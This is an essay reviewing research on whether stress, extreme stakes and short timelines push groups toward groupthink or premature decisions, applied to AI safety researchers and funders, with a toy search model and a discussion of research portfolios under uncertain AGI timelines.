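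Companies also influence researchers who don't work for them. For outsiders who want a company to use their research soon, Shah recommends talking to someone there before starting, and offering a solution or a way of measuring a problem. He thinks other research is worth doing too, but a researcher who expects transformative AI within two years might conclude that only the companies' own methods will be in place in time. She could then spend those years improving a plan she considers second-best. She would still have hope of finding a better plan but not of getting a company to adopt it, and asking her what she works on would not reveal which hope she had lost.

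One supporter of human intelligence enhancement recalled raising the idea with more than five funders, all of whom dismissed it because timelines were short. This is one person's memory of a few conversations, and the funders may have been right, since a mathematically gifted child conceived in 2027 would be too young to help align a system that arrives in 2029. It would be useful to know whether the funders had estimated how long each kind of enhancement would take, and whether they reconsidered the idea in 2025, when many forecasters' timelines lengthened. If their answer didn't depend on the forecasts, short timelines were probably not the real reason for it.

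## Whether stress makes groups seek agreement

Extreme stakes, short timelines and pessimism support the groupthink argument only if the stress they cause makes groups seek agreement. This premise is not specific to AI, so evidence about cabinets, juries, flight crews and student volunteers can test it.

Much of that evidence concerns a slightly different claim, that stress makes groups decide badly. A frightened committee might argue bitterly to the end and still choose poorly because its members couldn't concentrate, which wouldn't be groupthink.

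### Scoring the historical cases

Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous analysis of historical cases. They took the seven cases that Janis had analysed and added three that Janis thought were probably groupthink: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez after Cambodia captured the ship, and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Working from books and articles about each case, they used a Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a fixed set of statements about a group from least to most accurate. They could then compare each group with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilance.

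The comparison confirmed Janis's verdict on all seven of his own cases and classed appeasement as groupthink, but the two rescues didn't fit. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) quotes Tetlock and colleagues' conclusion that policy-makers in both rescues "displayed many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink", although both outcomes were disappointing. Ford's and Carter's advisers were surely under stress, since they had captives to save and risked public humiliation.

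Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain across the ten cases. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, while the stressful situation and cohesion were each only weakly linked to it. Tetlock and colleagues suggested a simpler theory that leaves out stress and cohesion.

This is about as direct a test of the premise as historical cases allow, but ten cases are very few for a model with so many links. All ten decisions were also high-stakes. If everyone in a study smokes twenty cigarettes a day, smoking can't explain which of them get lung cancer, even if it causes most of the cases. Stress could likewise have an effect that doesn't show up in a comparison of governments that were nearly all in trouble.

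Clark McCauley's 1989 reanalysis has the same weakness. He found that situational factors, including time pressure, didn't predict which of eight decisions involved groupthink. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted his own plan, and members with similar backgrounds. Cohesion couldn't predict groupthink because all eight groups were cohesive.

McCauley's results are stronger evidence against the idea that each extra antecedent makes groupthink more likely. Of the eight antecedents he lists, the Pearl Harbor commanders had three and fell into groupthink, while the planners of the Marshall Plan had four and didn't. The advisers who approved the Bay of Pigs landing and those who chose the naval blockade of Cuba both had five, but only the Bay of Pigs group fell into groupthink. A critic therefore can't show much about groupthink among AI safety researchers by counting how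 many of Janis's conditions they meet.

In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow returned to the 19 Cold War crises that Herek, Janis and Huth had scored. Errors in handling information were more common in groups without a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure. They were not more common after a recent failure, which Janis had listed as a source of stress. For *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow examined 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to judge the outcomes. Stress and time limits made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the groups processed information, but group structure was significantly related to the outcomes.

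They extended the work to 39 cases in a 2010 book, which Fulton (2010) reviewed in *Group Thinking*. Only one of eleven features of the situation, which included the level of threat, had a statistically significant effect on the outcome, and that result may be due to chance. If eleven independent features had no effect, there would still be about a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹¹). With only 39 cases, the analysis could also have missed moderate effects.

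In some groups, stress may do harm indirectly, by frightening leaders into canceling reviews and no longer inviting outsiders. The damage would then appear in the statistics as an effect of the missing procedures. But this doesn't explain the 1996 result well, because a *tradition* of methodical procedure exists before the crisis starts. And if stress regularly ruined procedures, it should have had more effect on information processing in the 2002 study.

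The best historical evidence for the premise that stress makes groups seek agreement comes from a single case. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer found 88 statements bearing on groupthink in the official report on the Challenger disaster, with twice as many supporting it as opposing it. The ratio of supporting to opposing statements rose during the last 24 hours before the launch and stayed high, as the premise predicts for a group nearing a deadline. Aldag and Fuller object that the rise might just show people converging on a solution, as any group does when it has to decide by a certain time. A comparison with an uneventful launch would help, but Esser and Lindoerfer didn't have one.

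All these studies depend on what historians knew about the meetings, and careful scoring can't correct errors in the histories. *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* reviewed evidence that had come out since Janis first proposed his theory 25 years earlier, including declassified documents and memoirs, and found that much of it didn't support his account of the two decisions. People who score a famous fiasco also know how it ended, which may make it easier for them to find faults in the procedure.

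### Deliberation in the missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that extreme danger alone causes groupthink. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers wanted to act before the missiles were ready to fire, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war. He announced a blockade six days later, on 22 October.

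According to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the first morning's meeting ended with an understanding that a Pentagon team would analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. Dean Rusk and others at the State Department would work out how to act against the missiles without surprising America's allies and perhaps losing their support.

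Three days later the advisers still had no agreed plan. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists eighteen participants, and the president isn't one of them. Rusk opened the meeting by asking a colleague whether he was ready to present a programme to the group, and the colleague said he was not. It is harder to defer to a leader who is out of the room, though people can still guess what he wants.

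By then Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had long wanted to invade Cuba and now argued for at least an air strike. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, their doubts about a blockade added to his own, so he put off the decision and let his advisers continue under his brother Robert. When he chose the blockade, he also ordered preparations for a possible air strike within 48 to 72 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. By Janis's standards, a contingency plan like this is a sign of a careful decision.

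The record of these discussions is unusually reliable because Kennedy secretly taped many of them. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Welch and Blight value the tapes for their candour, since the only participants who knew about them were the president and possibly his brother.

The advisers did have some advantages that a group facing a new kind of threat might lack. American forces had already drawn up plans for a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, so the advisers could compare options prepared in calmer times. The Joint Chiefs barely changed the position they had held before the crisis, which suggests that the president's willingness to hear both sides mattered more than any general effect of danger on the people involved.

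The case shows that extreme danger and a short deadline don't always produce groupthink. Janis's full stress condition also requires low hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, so the case isn't a counterexample to it. For the first few days the leader had no settled plan, and he kept listening to critics once he had a favourite. If McCauley is right that the advisers' quick agreement on a military response was groupthink, stress may have done some harm before the careful deliberation began.

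### Threat and cohesion in the laboratory

Turner and colleagues were the first to vary threat and cohesion independently. They put 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three and gave each group a problem about a factory where workers assembling car instrument panels had fallen behind, largely because work kept piling up in front of one ageing worker. Coders rated the groups' solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1 because the case materials ruled it out, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7. Groups that don't search widely for solutions tend to settle on taking the ageing worker off his station, which scores 3.

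To threaten a group, the experimenters set up a video camera and said they would use tapes of groups that worked badly as training material, on campus and in companies. To make a group cohesive, they gave it a name, put the name on the members' tags and had the members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. In the groups with low cohesion, members wore no tags and listed their differences.

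| Mean quality of solution (1 to 7) | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat raised the solution scores of groups with low cohesion by about a point and a half and lowered those of cohesive groups by about a point. The decline in cohesive groups wasn't statistically significant in this experiment, though it appeared again in a later one. Averaged over both levels of cohesion, threatened groups did slightly better (3.13 against 2.86), so the results support the claim that threat damages group decisions only for groups whose members already see themselves as a unit.

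The students' reports give little sign that threat made them seek agreement. Threatened students said they were less annoyed when someone raised a conflicting view (1.68 against 2.07 on a seven-point scale). They were also less likely to say that their group had stopped searching once it had an acceptable solution (3.55 against 4.69). Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance, but they were the opposite of what Janis predicted. Threat had no detectable effect on how many alternatives the students listed or how much they thought the others agreed with the solution. The only symptom that clearly increased was rationalisation, as threatened students wrote more favourable thoughts about their group's choice.

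A rush to the obvious answer also doesn't easily explain the quality scores. A group that adopted that answer would have scored 3, but the cohesive groups under threat averaged 2.39, so some of them must have chosen a worse one.

Turner and colleagues give a good reason not to fully trust the students' reports. Janis noticed that groups sometimes let a dissenter raise objections that don't threaten the plan, which lets everyone believe the group tolerates dissent. Members of such a group could sincerely say that disagreement didn't annoy them. An observer who counted the objections and recorded what happened to each would provide better evidence.

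The experimenters also had trouble confirming that they had created any threat. When they asked the students how apprehensive, tense and stressed they had felt, the threatened groups didn't report more threat overall than the others. The cohesive groups under threat gave the highest ratings (2.47 out of 7), followed by the groups with neither threat nor cohesion (2.38). These two sets of groups also produced the worst solutions. Feeling stressed may have led to poor work regardless of which condition the students were in. But the students answered after finishing the task, so those whose discussions had gone badly may have felt tense for that reason. Even the highest average was low, so the experiment is a poor guide to severe stress.

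Other laboratory evidence gives more support to the idea that stress makes groups seek agreement. Callaway, Marriott and Esser found in 1985 that groups working under groupthink conditions reported more anxiety. Groups of highly dominant people, who presumably find arguments less stressful, were less anxious, voiced more disagreement and made better decisions. But dominant people differ from others in more than their anxiety, and these groups also voiced more agreement, so they may just have talked more. Choi and Kim, drawing on a 1995 review, concluded that external threat, particularly time pressure, appeared to promote the symptoms of groupthink in laboratory studies.

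None of these experiments reproduced all of Janis's stress condition. Turner and colleagues used the obvious answer, moving Joe, in place of a plan promoted by a leader. The experimenters did not tell the groups that a better answer was unlikely to exist, or measure whether the groups thought so. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about low hope of a better answer, the part of the condition that matters most to the argument about pessimistic researchers.

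### An excuse for failure

Turner and colleagues thought that threatened groups might be protecting their image. People who doubt their ability sometimes handicap themselves, for instance by trying less hard, so that they can blame failure on something other than incompetence. A cohesive group could do the same. If so, giving the group an excuse in advance should remove its need to handicap itself and improve its decisions.

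They tested this on another 123 students, again in groups of three and all with the cohesion treatment. Some groups faced no threat. Others faced a stronger version of the video threat and signed release forms for the tapes. A third set faced the same threat while synthesiser music played in the background, and were told the music would probably harm their performance. A sign in view of the camera said that distracting music was playing. The music had made no difference to performance in a pilot study with 40 groups, so it gave the students an excuse without making the task harder.

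Threatened groups without the music averaged 2.17 for decision quality. Threatened groups that had the music as an excuse averaged 3.68, almost the same as groups that faced no threat (3.66). This time the check on the threat worked. Students with the music felt at least as threatened as those without it, so the excuse improved their decisions without removing the threat.

The experiment suggests that fear of looking incompetent is what harms cohesive groups, which fits Janis's definition of threat as a danger to self-esteem. But the measures of agreement again did not change. The threatened groups took about 26 minutes to decide and the others about 20, so rushing can't explain the threatened groups' poor scores. Turner and colleagues see groupthink as a shared effort to prevent a negative image of the group. Their results fit that description reasonably well, but don't show that the groups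 did this by seeking agreement.

If the same process affects AI safety researchers, extreme pessimism might protect them from it. Someone who believes that alignment is almost impossible already has an excuse for failing, just as the students could blame the music. A team that has assured the public that its methods will work has more to lose from discovering that they don't. This is speculation based on a task about a factory, but it suggests that critics should look for groupthink in confident teams as well as despairing ones.

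### Conformity or openness

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, directly measured how often people under stress gave up their own judgement for someone else's. They recruited 78 men from a US Navy technical school. Each man believed he was working with a partner shown live on closed-circuit television, but the partner was a recording. For half the men, the partner was a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them. For the other half, he was a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked.

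Each trainee looked at 25 slides, each with two chequered patterns, and judged which pattern had more white. For each slide he made a first choice, saw his partner's choice and then made a final one. The experimenters had arranged for the partner to disagree on most slides. To cause stress, they told some of the men that only their own final answers would count as the team's score and, falsely, that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task.

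When the partner disagreed, men paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer 57.0% of the time without stress and 41.1% with it. Men paired with the seaman kept theirs 73.3% of the time without stress and 59.5% with it. The partner's rank had a large effect, but stress lowered the rate by a similar amount in both groups.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that stress makes people agree more. Under stress, subordinates deferred more, but the men of higher rank also listened more, so a group like this wouldn't necessarily end up with the leader's plan. This counts against what many researchers on organisations had argued, which was that stress moves decisions up the hierarchy, with subordinates deferring more and leaders listening less.

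Driskell and Salas call the change an increase in receptivity, and consider it mostly good news about leaders. But conformity would look the same on their task. They chose slides that gave no objective basis for a correct answer, so changing an answer couldn't make it better or worse. The men's deference to the lieutenant looks more like conformity than openness, since officers presumably aren't better at judging how much of a pattern is white. However, the men also deferred to him without stress, and stress didn't widen the gap between the ranks.

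A version of the task with correct answers could distinguish between the two explanations. Some partners would be right 80% of the time and others 40%, and the trainees would see their records beforehand. If stress made trainees more open to information, they should follow the accurate partners more often, but not the inaccurate ones. If it made them conform, they should follow both more often, and their scores with inaccurate partners would fall.

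The stress treatment also combined physical danger with extra responsibility for the team's score. Driskell and Salas suggest that the men may have taken their partner's answers to share the blame. That motive differs from the one in Janis's theory, in which people agree to protect a warm atmosphere in the group. The men had never met their partners and didn't discuss anything with them.

Evidence from aviation suggests that deference under stress can be dangerous when a decision has a right answer. Driskell and Salas describe a study in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach of a simulated flight. A quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer didn't take control. An AI safety team that defers to its director for a few months has more opportunities to recover than a crew about to land, but it may take longer to find out that the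 director was wrong.

Driskell and Salas warned that the stress they studied was ambient, meaning that doing the task well did nothing to remove it. Groups might behave differently in a flight emergency, where good work removes the threat. AI safety researchers fall between these cases, because solving alignment would remove the danger they fear, but nothing any of them does on an ordinary day will noticeably reduce it.

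### Early choices and familiar responses

Stress can also make people who are working alone decide before they have considered every option. In a 1987 experiment, Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer. Some were under stress they could control, some were under stress they couldn't control, and some were under none. Stressed students more often chose an answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Being able to control the stress made no difference. Unlike the participants in the experiments on need for closure, these students had no time limit, so the stress itself seems to have been responsible.

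How Keinan's students scanned the options was related to how often they answered correctly, so skipping some options probably made them less accurate. This supports the conclusion of AI safety's critics that stress leads to premature closure, without relying on the premise that stress makes groups seek agreement. A hundred researchers who each stopped looking too soon could leave the field with a badly chosen strategy even if none of them cared what the others thought. Whether they would all choose the *same* strategy, though, depends on what they saw first. The students also chose from a short list on a screen, while a researcher choosing a direction has to discover or invent many of her options.

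*When Stressed, People Are Quicker to Jump to the Worst Conclusions*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment at University College London. Volunteers played a game in which they were rewarded for correctly judging whether they were in a desirable or an undesirable environment. Before the game, the researchers told 40 of them that they would have to give a surprise speech to a panel of judges. These volunteers needed weaker evidence than the others to conclude that they were in the undesirable environment, but equally strong evidence to conclude that they were in the desirable one. This is some evidence against the idea that stressed people cling to comforting beliefs.

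Groups in Janis's cases explained warnings away, whereas these stressed individuals accepted bad news more easily. If the result applies to AI safety researchers, stress might make them too quick to believe that a plan is failing. It could also make them overestimate the danger, so that some of the pessimism critics see as a cause of stress is actually an effect of it. But the participants were playing a game and had only a few minutes of stage fright, so the result can't establish either possibility for people who have thought about AI for years.

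Researchers on organisations often explain poor reactions to danger with the threat-rigidity thesis, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton put forward in 1981. As Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarises it, individuals, groups and organisations under threat all take in less information and concentrate control at higher levels. Both changes push them towards whatever response they have practised most.

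Rigidity can produce the same stubbornness as groupthink even when nobody is seeking agreement. A director who makes every decision herself during a crisis and returns to familiar methods doesn't need to persuade anyone. Those methods may work well if the threat resembles earlier ones, as a hotel fire resembles other fires. They are riskier against a new kind of threat, and many AI safety researchers think superhuman AI would be very new.

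Staw and colleagues based the thesis entirely on a review of earlier studies. Driskell and Salas's experiment contradicts its claim that control becomes more centralised, at least in pairs, because the senior partners gave up some of their control. Driskell and Salas suggest that leaders may centralise decisions only in larger organisations, where they can choose a few trusted sources of information from many. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work on the thesis and found it popular but underdeveloped. Researchers have often used it without keeping to its assumptions, and have yet to establish which kinds of threat cause rigidity and under what conditions. Critics who cite threat-rigidity against AI safety are therefore relying on a theory whose limits are still unknown, and applying it to a threat that nobody has experienced.

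In their own study, Choi and Kim asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis their team had been through in the past year that involved threat, surprise and time pressure. The employees rated their team from 1 to 6 on six of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink.

The symptoms formed two clusters rather than a single syndrome. Choi and Kim named one "concurrence seeking" (pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship) and the other "group identity" (illusions of invulnerability and unanimity, and belief in the group's morality). Teams with more concurrence seeking reported more defects in their decisions (a correlation of 0.44), while teams with a stronger group identity reported fewer defects and thought they had handled the crisis better (a correlation of 0.47 with performance).

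Every team had been in a crisis, so the study can't show whether crises make teams seek agreement. The average score for concurrence-seeking was 3.16, slightly below the middle of the scale, so members of the typical team didn't think they had silenced one another much during a threatening, surprising and rushed event. The employees were judging themselves from memory, and the group identity ratings were not very reliable, so the encouraging finding about confident teams needs confirmation. Even so, critics shouldn't treat high morale in an AI safety organisation as a sign of concurrence-seeking.

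### Procedures and accountability

Esser describes a 1992 analysis by Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. They found five of the seven conditions that Janis thought would cause groupthink, including a stressful situation, but no symptoms of groupthink and no defects in the decision. They credited this mostly to the jurors' methodical procedures. The jury also had no leader pushing a favourite verdict, so the case can't show whether procedure or leadership mattered more. It fits the historical studies, in which both predicted groupthink better than stress did.

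Three of four laboratory studies of decision procedures gave some support to Janis's view that poor procedures lead to groupthink. In one of these studies, in 1978, John Courtright told some groups that time was limited and that they needed to cooperate, and told others only about the time limit. According to Turner and colleagues, cohesive groups that heard both messages voiced less disagreement than all the other groups, which suggests that the call to cooperate mattered more than the time limit. But Aldag and Fuller report that these groups differed significantly only from less cohesive groups given the same instructions, so the comparison with groups told only about the time limit is less certain. If the call to cooperate was responsible, a manager who says "we all need to pull together" may suppress objections more than the deadline does.

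Leaders can also produce agreement without stress. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preference early tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups did. If an AI safety team agrees with its director, the director's habits may explain this better than the team's p(doom).

Airlines have tried to change how crews behave by training them to work together, an approach known as crew resource management. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends this training as one way to make organisations less rigid in emergencies. Driskell and Salas emphasise that it has to include the captain. They cite research in which lower-status members spoke up somewhat more after assertiveness training, but met considerable hostility from higher-status members who thought they were behaving inappropriately. A safety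 team might get the same result if it tells its junior researchers to challenge the strategy without preparing its senior ones to be challenged.

Accountability is another possible protection. In a 1991 study, Marceline Kroon, Paul 't Hart and Dirk van Kreveld asked groups to play prison administrators and make three decisions after a riot. They told some groups that each member would have to answer for the decisions, told others that the group would answer as a whole, and told the rest neither. Accountable groups found it harder to agree. Their members tried harder to influence one another, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, and their decisions were rated better, though by only one rater. Individual accountability had the strongest effects. A follow-up in 1992 found similar benefits in groups of men but not in groups of women.

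Kroon and colleagues expected accountability to help against the pessimistic kind of groupthink but not the optimistic kind. If so, it would suit pessimistic researchers. But their expectation seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' finding that cohesive groups do better when they have an excuse for poor performance. Turner and colleagues also warn that outside experts, devil's advocates and second-chance meetings could make matters worse if the group feels its reputation is under attack.

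The two findings are compatible if groups are held accountable for how they decide but can be excused for bad outcomes. A funder could ask each member of a grant committee to write down which alternatives they considered and what would change their mind, while telling the committee that most of the projects will probably fail. Members would then have a reason to raise doubts and less reason to protect the committee's record. No experiment has tested this combination, but funders could do so at little cost with existing committees.

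## When committing early is justified

A researcher accused of settling on a strategy too soon can reply that time is short. If AI will overtake human researchers next year, anyone who spends the year comparing strategies will have no time left to carry one out. Deciding quickly would then be correct, and nobody would need to cite stress to explain it.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't excuse every quick decision. A short deadline makes searching more expensive without making it worthless.

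### A standard for premature closure

Closure is premature when the benefits of further search would still have outweighed the harm from delay. A critic therefore has to estimate how much another month of searching would probably have improved the plan, and how much harm a month's delay would have done. Both estimates should rest on what people could reasonably have known at the time. If a team stops searching a week before somebody else has a brilliant idea, that is bad luck and doesn't show that the team was closed-minded.

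Whether a team was right to stop searching does not depend on how its members felt. Even a terrified team may stop at the right moment. Stress might explain why a team misjudged the value of searching further, but a critic must first show that the team misjudged it.

The evidence should support the deadline, because otherwise people who had scared themselves into thinking they had six weeks could justify any decision made in that time. Some disputes about premature closure will therefore be disputes about timelines. A critic who expects transformative AI in 2045 and a team that expects it in 2028 may agree completely about how to search but disagree about when to stop searching.

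### A simple model of search

Suppose a team has T months before its work stops mattering. It searches for t months, then spends the remaining time carrying out the best plan it has found. Plan quality runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the length of the search:

q(t) = 1 − 0.6e^(−t/6)

The first plan the team thinks of has a quality of 0.4. Searching halves the gap between the best plan so far and a perfect one about every four months, so early months help more than later ones. A plan also does more good the longer the team has to carry it out, so its total value is:

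q(t)(1 − t/T)

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured how fast AI safety strategies improve with search.

The team should keep searching as long as another month would improve the plan by a larger percentage than the percentage of the remaining time it would use. With a year available, the two percentages are equal, at about 11%, after about 2.6 months.

| Months available | Best search time (months) | Plan quality when search stops | Total value | Total value of adopting the first plan at once |
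|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 5.4 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 14.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A team with one year should accept a plan that a team with ten years should reject. Stopping the search after 2.6 months is exactly right for the team with one year but a year too soon for the team with ten. An observer therefore can't tell from the speed of a decision alone whether a team committed too early.

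But even the team with one year should spend more than a fifth of that year searching. If it adopts the first plan immediately, it loses about 16% of the value it could have achieved. With these numbers, skipping the search is best only when the team has four months or less.

The best search time also depends on how good the first plan is. Suppose its quality is 0.9, roughly the confidence Tomas had in his company's plan. Searching would then be worthwhile only if the team had more than 54 months. A team with little hope of finding a better plan can therefore be justified in committing to the first plan immediately, even with four years left, if that plan really is that good.

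### When the deadline is uncertain

Researchers don't know how long they have. Suppose the team thinks deadlines of 24 months and 120 months are equally likely. The average is 72 months, but the team should act as if it had 40, because each month of searching uses up a much larger share of a short deadline than of a long one. The best search time is then about 8 months.

If the team plans only for the short case, it stops after 5.4 months, about 2.6 months early, and loses about 3% of the expected value. Planning only for the long case loses about 10%. This gives some support to people who lean towards short timelines, since stopping a little too soon loses little when the odds are even.

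Planning only for the 24-month deadline loses more value as that deadline becomes less likely. If the team had only a 10% chance of facing it, this plan would lose about 10% of the expected value. So a team that hears mostly about the shortest forecasts and treats them as typical can lose a good deal even if no one on it feels rushed.

### What the model leaves out

Real teams often learn most once they start to carry out a plan, whereas in the model they stop learning at that point. The team leader who doubts her monitoring software might find out more by running it on a new system for three months than by reading about it for six. This is a reason to start early, but she can do so without making a final decision. She can begin work on monitoring in January and still compare it with other directions in March.

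A team that can switch plans in a month loses little by starting with the wrong one. Teams have more reason to keep looking for alternatives when a choice is irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous technique. Even when a team could change its plan, it may never reconsider a provisional choice if time pressure makes people stick with their first answer, as research on need for closure suggests.

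Plans can also improve just because time passes. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) used the term nearsightedness for the problem that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then discover that mainstream researchers would have done it anyway. Ord guessed that specific research at that time could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, but that working out which direction to take, or recruiting more people, might be worth ten times as much if done early.

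Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Someone who now expects transformative AI within two years has little reason to wait for a clearer view, and should mostly do direct work. But Ord also pointed out that some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before. Although the model assumes that half the time gives half the value, a project with five one-year stages may be worth nothing if it gets only three years.

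The model's most important omission is that it has only one team. If twenty teams each commit early to different plans and report what happens, their commitments can together amount to a thorough search. If all twenty commit to the same plan, the field stops exploring alternatives, even if each team thought about it for a year first.

### A correct belief and a bad portfolio

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who supports work on human intelligence enhancement, describes how funders can neglect long-term projects even when they are right about timelines. If everyone shares the same correct belief and each funder uses it to rank the available projects, their lists will look alike. Each funder pays for only the few projects at the top, so a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets no money, although the best overall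 portfolio would probably include some projects like it.

Suppose ten funders can each pay for one project, either fast or slow. All of them correctly believe there is a 70% chance of AGI arriving within ten years and a 30% chance of it arriving later. Each fast project has an independent 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe if AGI comes early, and does nothing otherwise. Each slow project has the same chance if AGI comes late.

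On its own, a fast project has a 14% chance of saving the world (0.7 × 0.2) and a slow one has a 6% chance, so each funder picks a fast project. Together, the ten fast projects have about a 62% chance of success. If three funders had picked slow projects instead, the chance would have been about 70%. Once four funders have backed fast projects, a fifth fast project adds slightly less to the chance of success than a first slow one would. The funders' mistake is not checking what the others are doing.

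Benson-Tilsen adds that the gap can perpetuate itself. People don't propose slow projects because they don't expect funding, so funders don't see good ones to fund, and funders don't mind much because they expect AGI soon. A funder could sincerely report that nobody had ever sent in a promising twenty-year proposal.

The outcome in this story doesn't depend on anyone being stressed, loyal to a group or afraid of disagreement. The devil's advocate that Janis recommends would achieve little on these grant committees, because each committee's reasoning is already sound. The committees instead need a shared list of who is funding what, or an agreement that one of them will specialise in slow projects.

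Benson-Tilsen's own median for AGI was around 2075, much later than leading AI safety forecasters were predicting by late 2026. He also thought that nobody could solve alignment within five years, which makes fast projects look nearly useless. The portfolio argument depends on neither belief, because it assumes the consensus is right. But it does require some real chance that AGI arrives later. If the ten funders were 95% sure that AGI would come within ten years, funding ten fast projects would be the right choice.

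The argument also depends on fast projects being much less useful if AGI comes late. If they worked equally well in both cases, nobody would need the slow ones. They would probably be somewhat less useful. Methods for monitoring today's models may be obsolete by 2045, but the people who developed them will still know how to do research.

### The case for concentrating on short timelines

People who favour fast projects can accept the point about portfolios and still argue that the best portfolio heavily favours work that would help if AGI comes early. Their main reason is that only people working now can help in that case, whereas many others will have time to help if AGI comes late.

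Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), comparing work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that researchers have very little idea how hard the problem is, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then matters ten times as much on a problem that will receive ten years of work in total as on one that will receive a hundred.

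Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates and took the medians. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but that present work was 1.5 times as well targeted on the early problem and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

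He then tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. This favours the late problem, where attention has longer to grow. The same colleagues' estimates gave a ratio of about 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie in between. He recommended separate efforts aimed at each scenario, with somewhat more attention to early AI than it was getting at the time.

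The result is fragile because only five people estimated how many more resources the late problem would receive, and their answers ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. With the lowest answer, the first model also favours the late problem. Early AI now looks far more likely than it did to Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, which strengthens the case for fast projects. But the case also depends on the early problem being neglected, so it weakens as more people concentrate on short timelines.

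Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published a more recent analysis, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It compares how much good people could do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

Forethought estimates that if humans avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% better if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with most of the power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

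Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can probably do much more in the 2027 case, since few others are ready to act. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Their money would go further around 2035, when there would be more organisations and trained people to fund. Resources may also grow by then. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would make it two to six times as large after eight years.

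Forethought describes this as a rough research note and isn't very confident in its conclusions. If it is broadly right, though, a researcher and a funder with the same timelines should make different plans. Dropping everything for the 2027 case may be a good decision for the researcher but not for the funder. It would be a bad sign if students, funders, engineers and civil servants all drew the same conclusion from the same forecast.

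### What an emergency justifies giving up

People who think time is short may give up sleep, friends, hobbies and wide reading, as well as time spent searching. In a LessWrong essay, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Anna Salamon (2022) tried to work out which of these sacrifices make sense. She had been involved in AI safety since at least 2008, and people often told her they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency.

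Her first principle is that the timescale matters. Someone who has to finish something in the next five hours may be right to skip sleep, but someone who wants to get as much as possible done over the next year will probably do better by sleeping.

The second principle is that whether to commit early depends on how well people know what to do. If you will lose your home unless you pay the mortgage, it may be worth working long hours at a job that dulls your mind, because you know the money will solve the problem. If you don't know what would solve the problem, it is better to protect your general abilities, even when the stakes are high and time is short, because they are more likely to be useful than whatever you would gain by sacrificing them.

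Similarly, in the search model, a team with a worse first plan should search longer, even when time is short. If the first plan has a quality of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the best search time for a team with a year rises from 2.6 months to about 4.3.

Salamon thought the period of greatest risk from AI could be two years away or more than thirty, but she based her advice more on how poorly people understood the problem than on the dates. She thought many people who were burning themselves out on one approach might have helped at least as much, even over five years, by building their general abilities instead. Her example was people exhausting themselves in more or less random machine learning internships because they thought AI risk required it.

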